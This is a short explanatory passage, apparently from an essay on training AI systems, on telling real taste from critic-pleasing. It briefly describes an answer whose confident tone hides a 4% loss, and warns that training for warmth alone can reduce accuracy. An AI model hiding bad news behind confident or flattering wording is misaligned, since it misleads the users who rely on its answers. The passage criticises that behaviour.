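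One way to tell taste from critic-pleasing is to ask whether people would still approve if they knew what had made them approve. Someone will probably like a birthday poem just as much after learning that it was written to suit their sense of humour, but a shopkeeper will not still approve of an answer after learning that its confident tone hid a 4% loss. Many tasks involve both taste and facts, as when a patient wants a medical answer to be kind and correct. Users' ratings can guide the tone of such answers, but the facts need a separate check because training for warmth alone can make a model less accurate.
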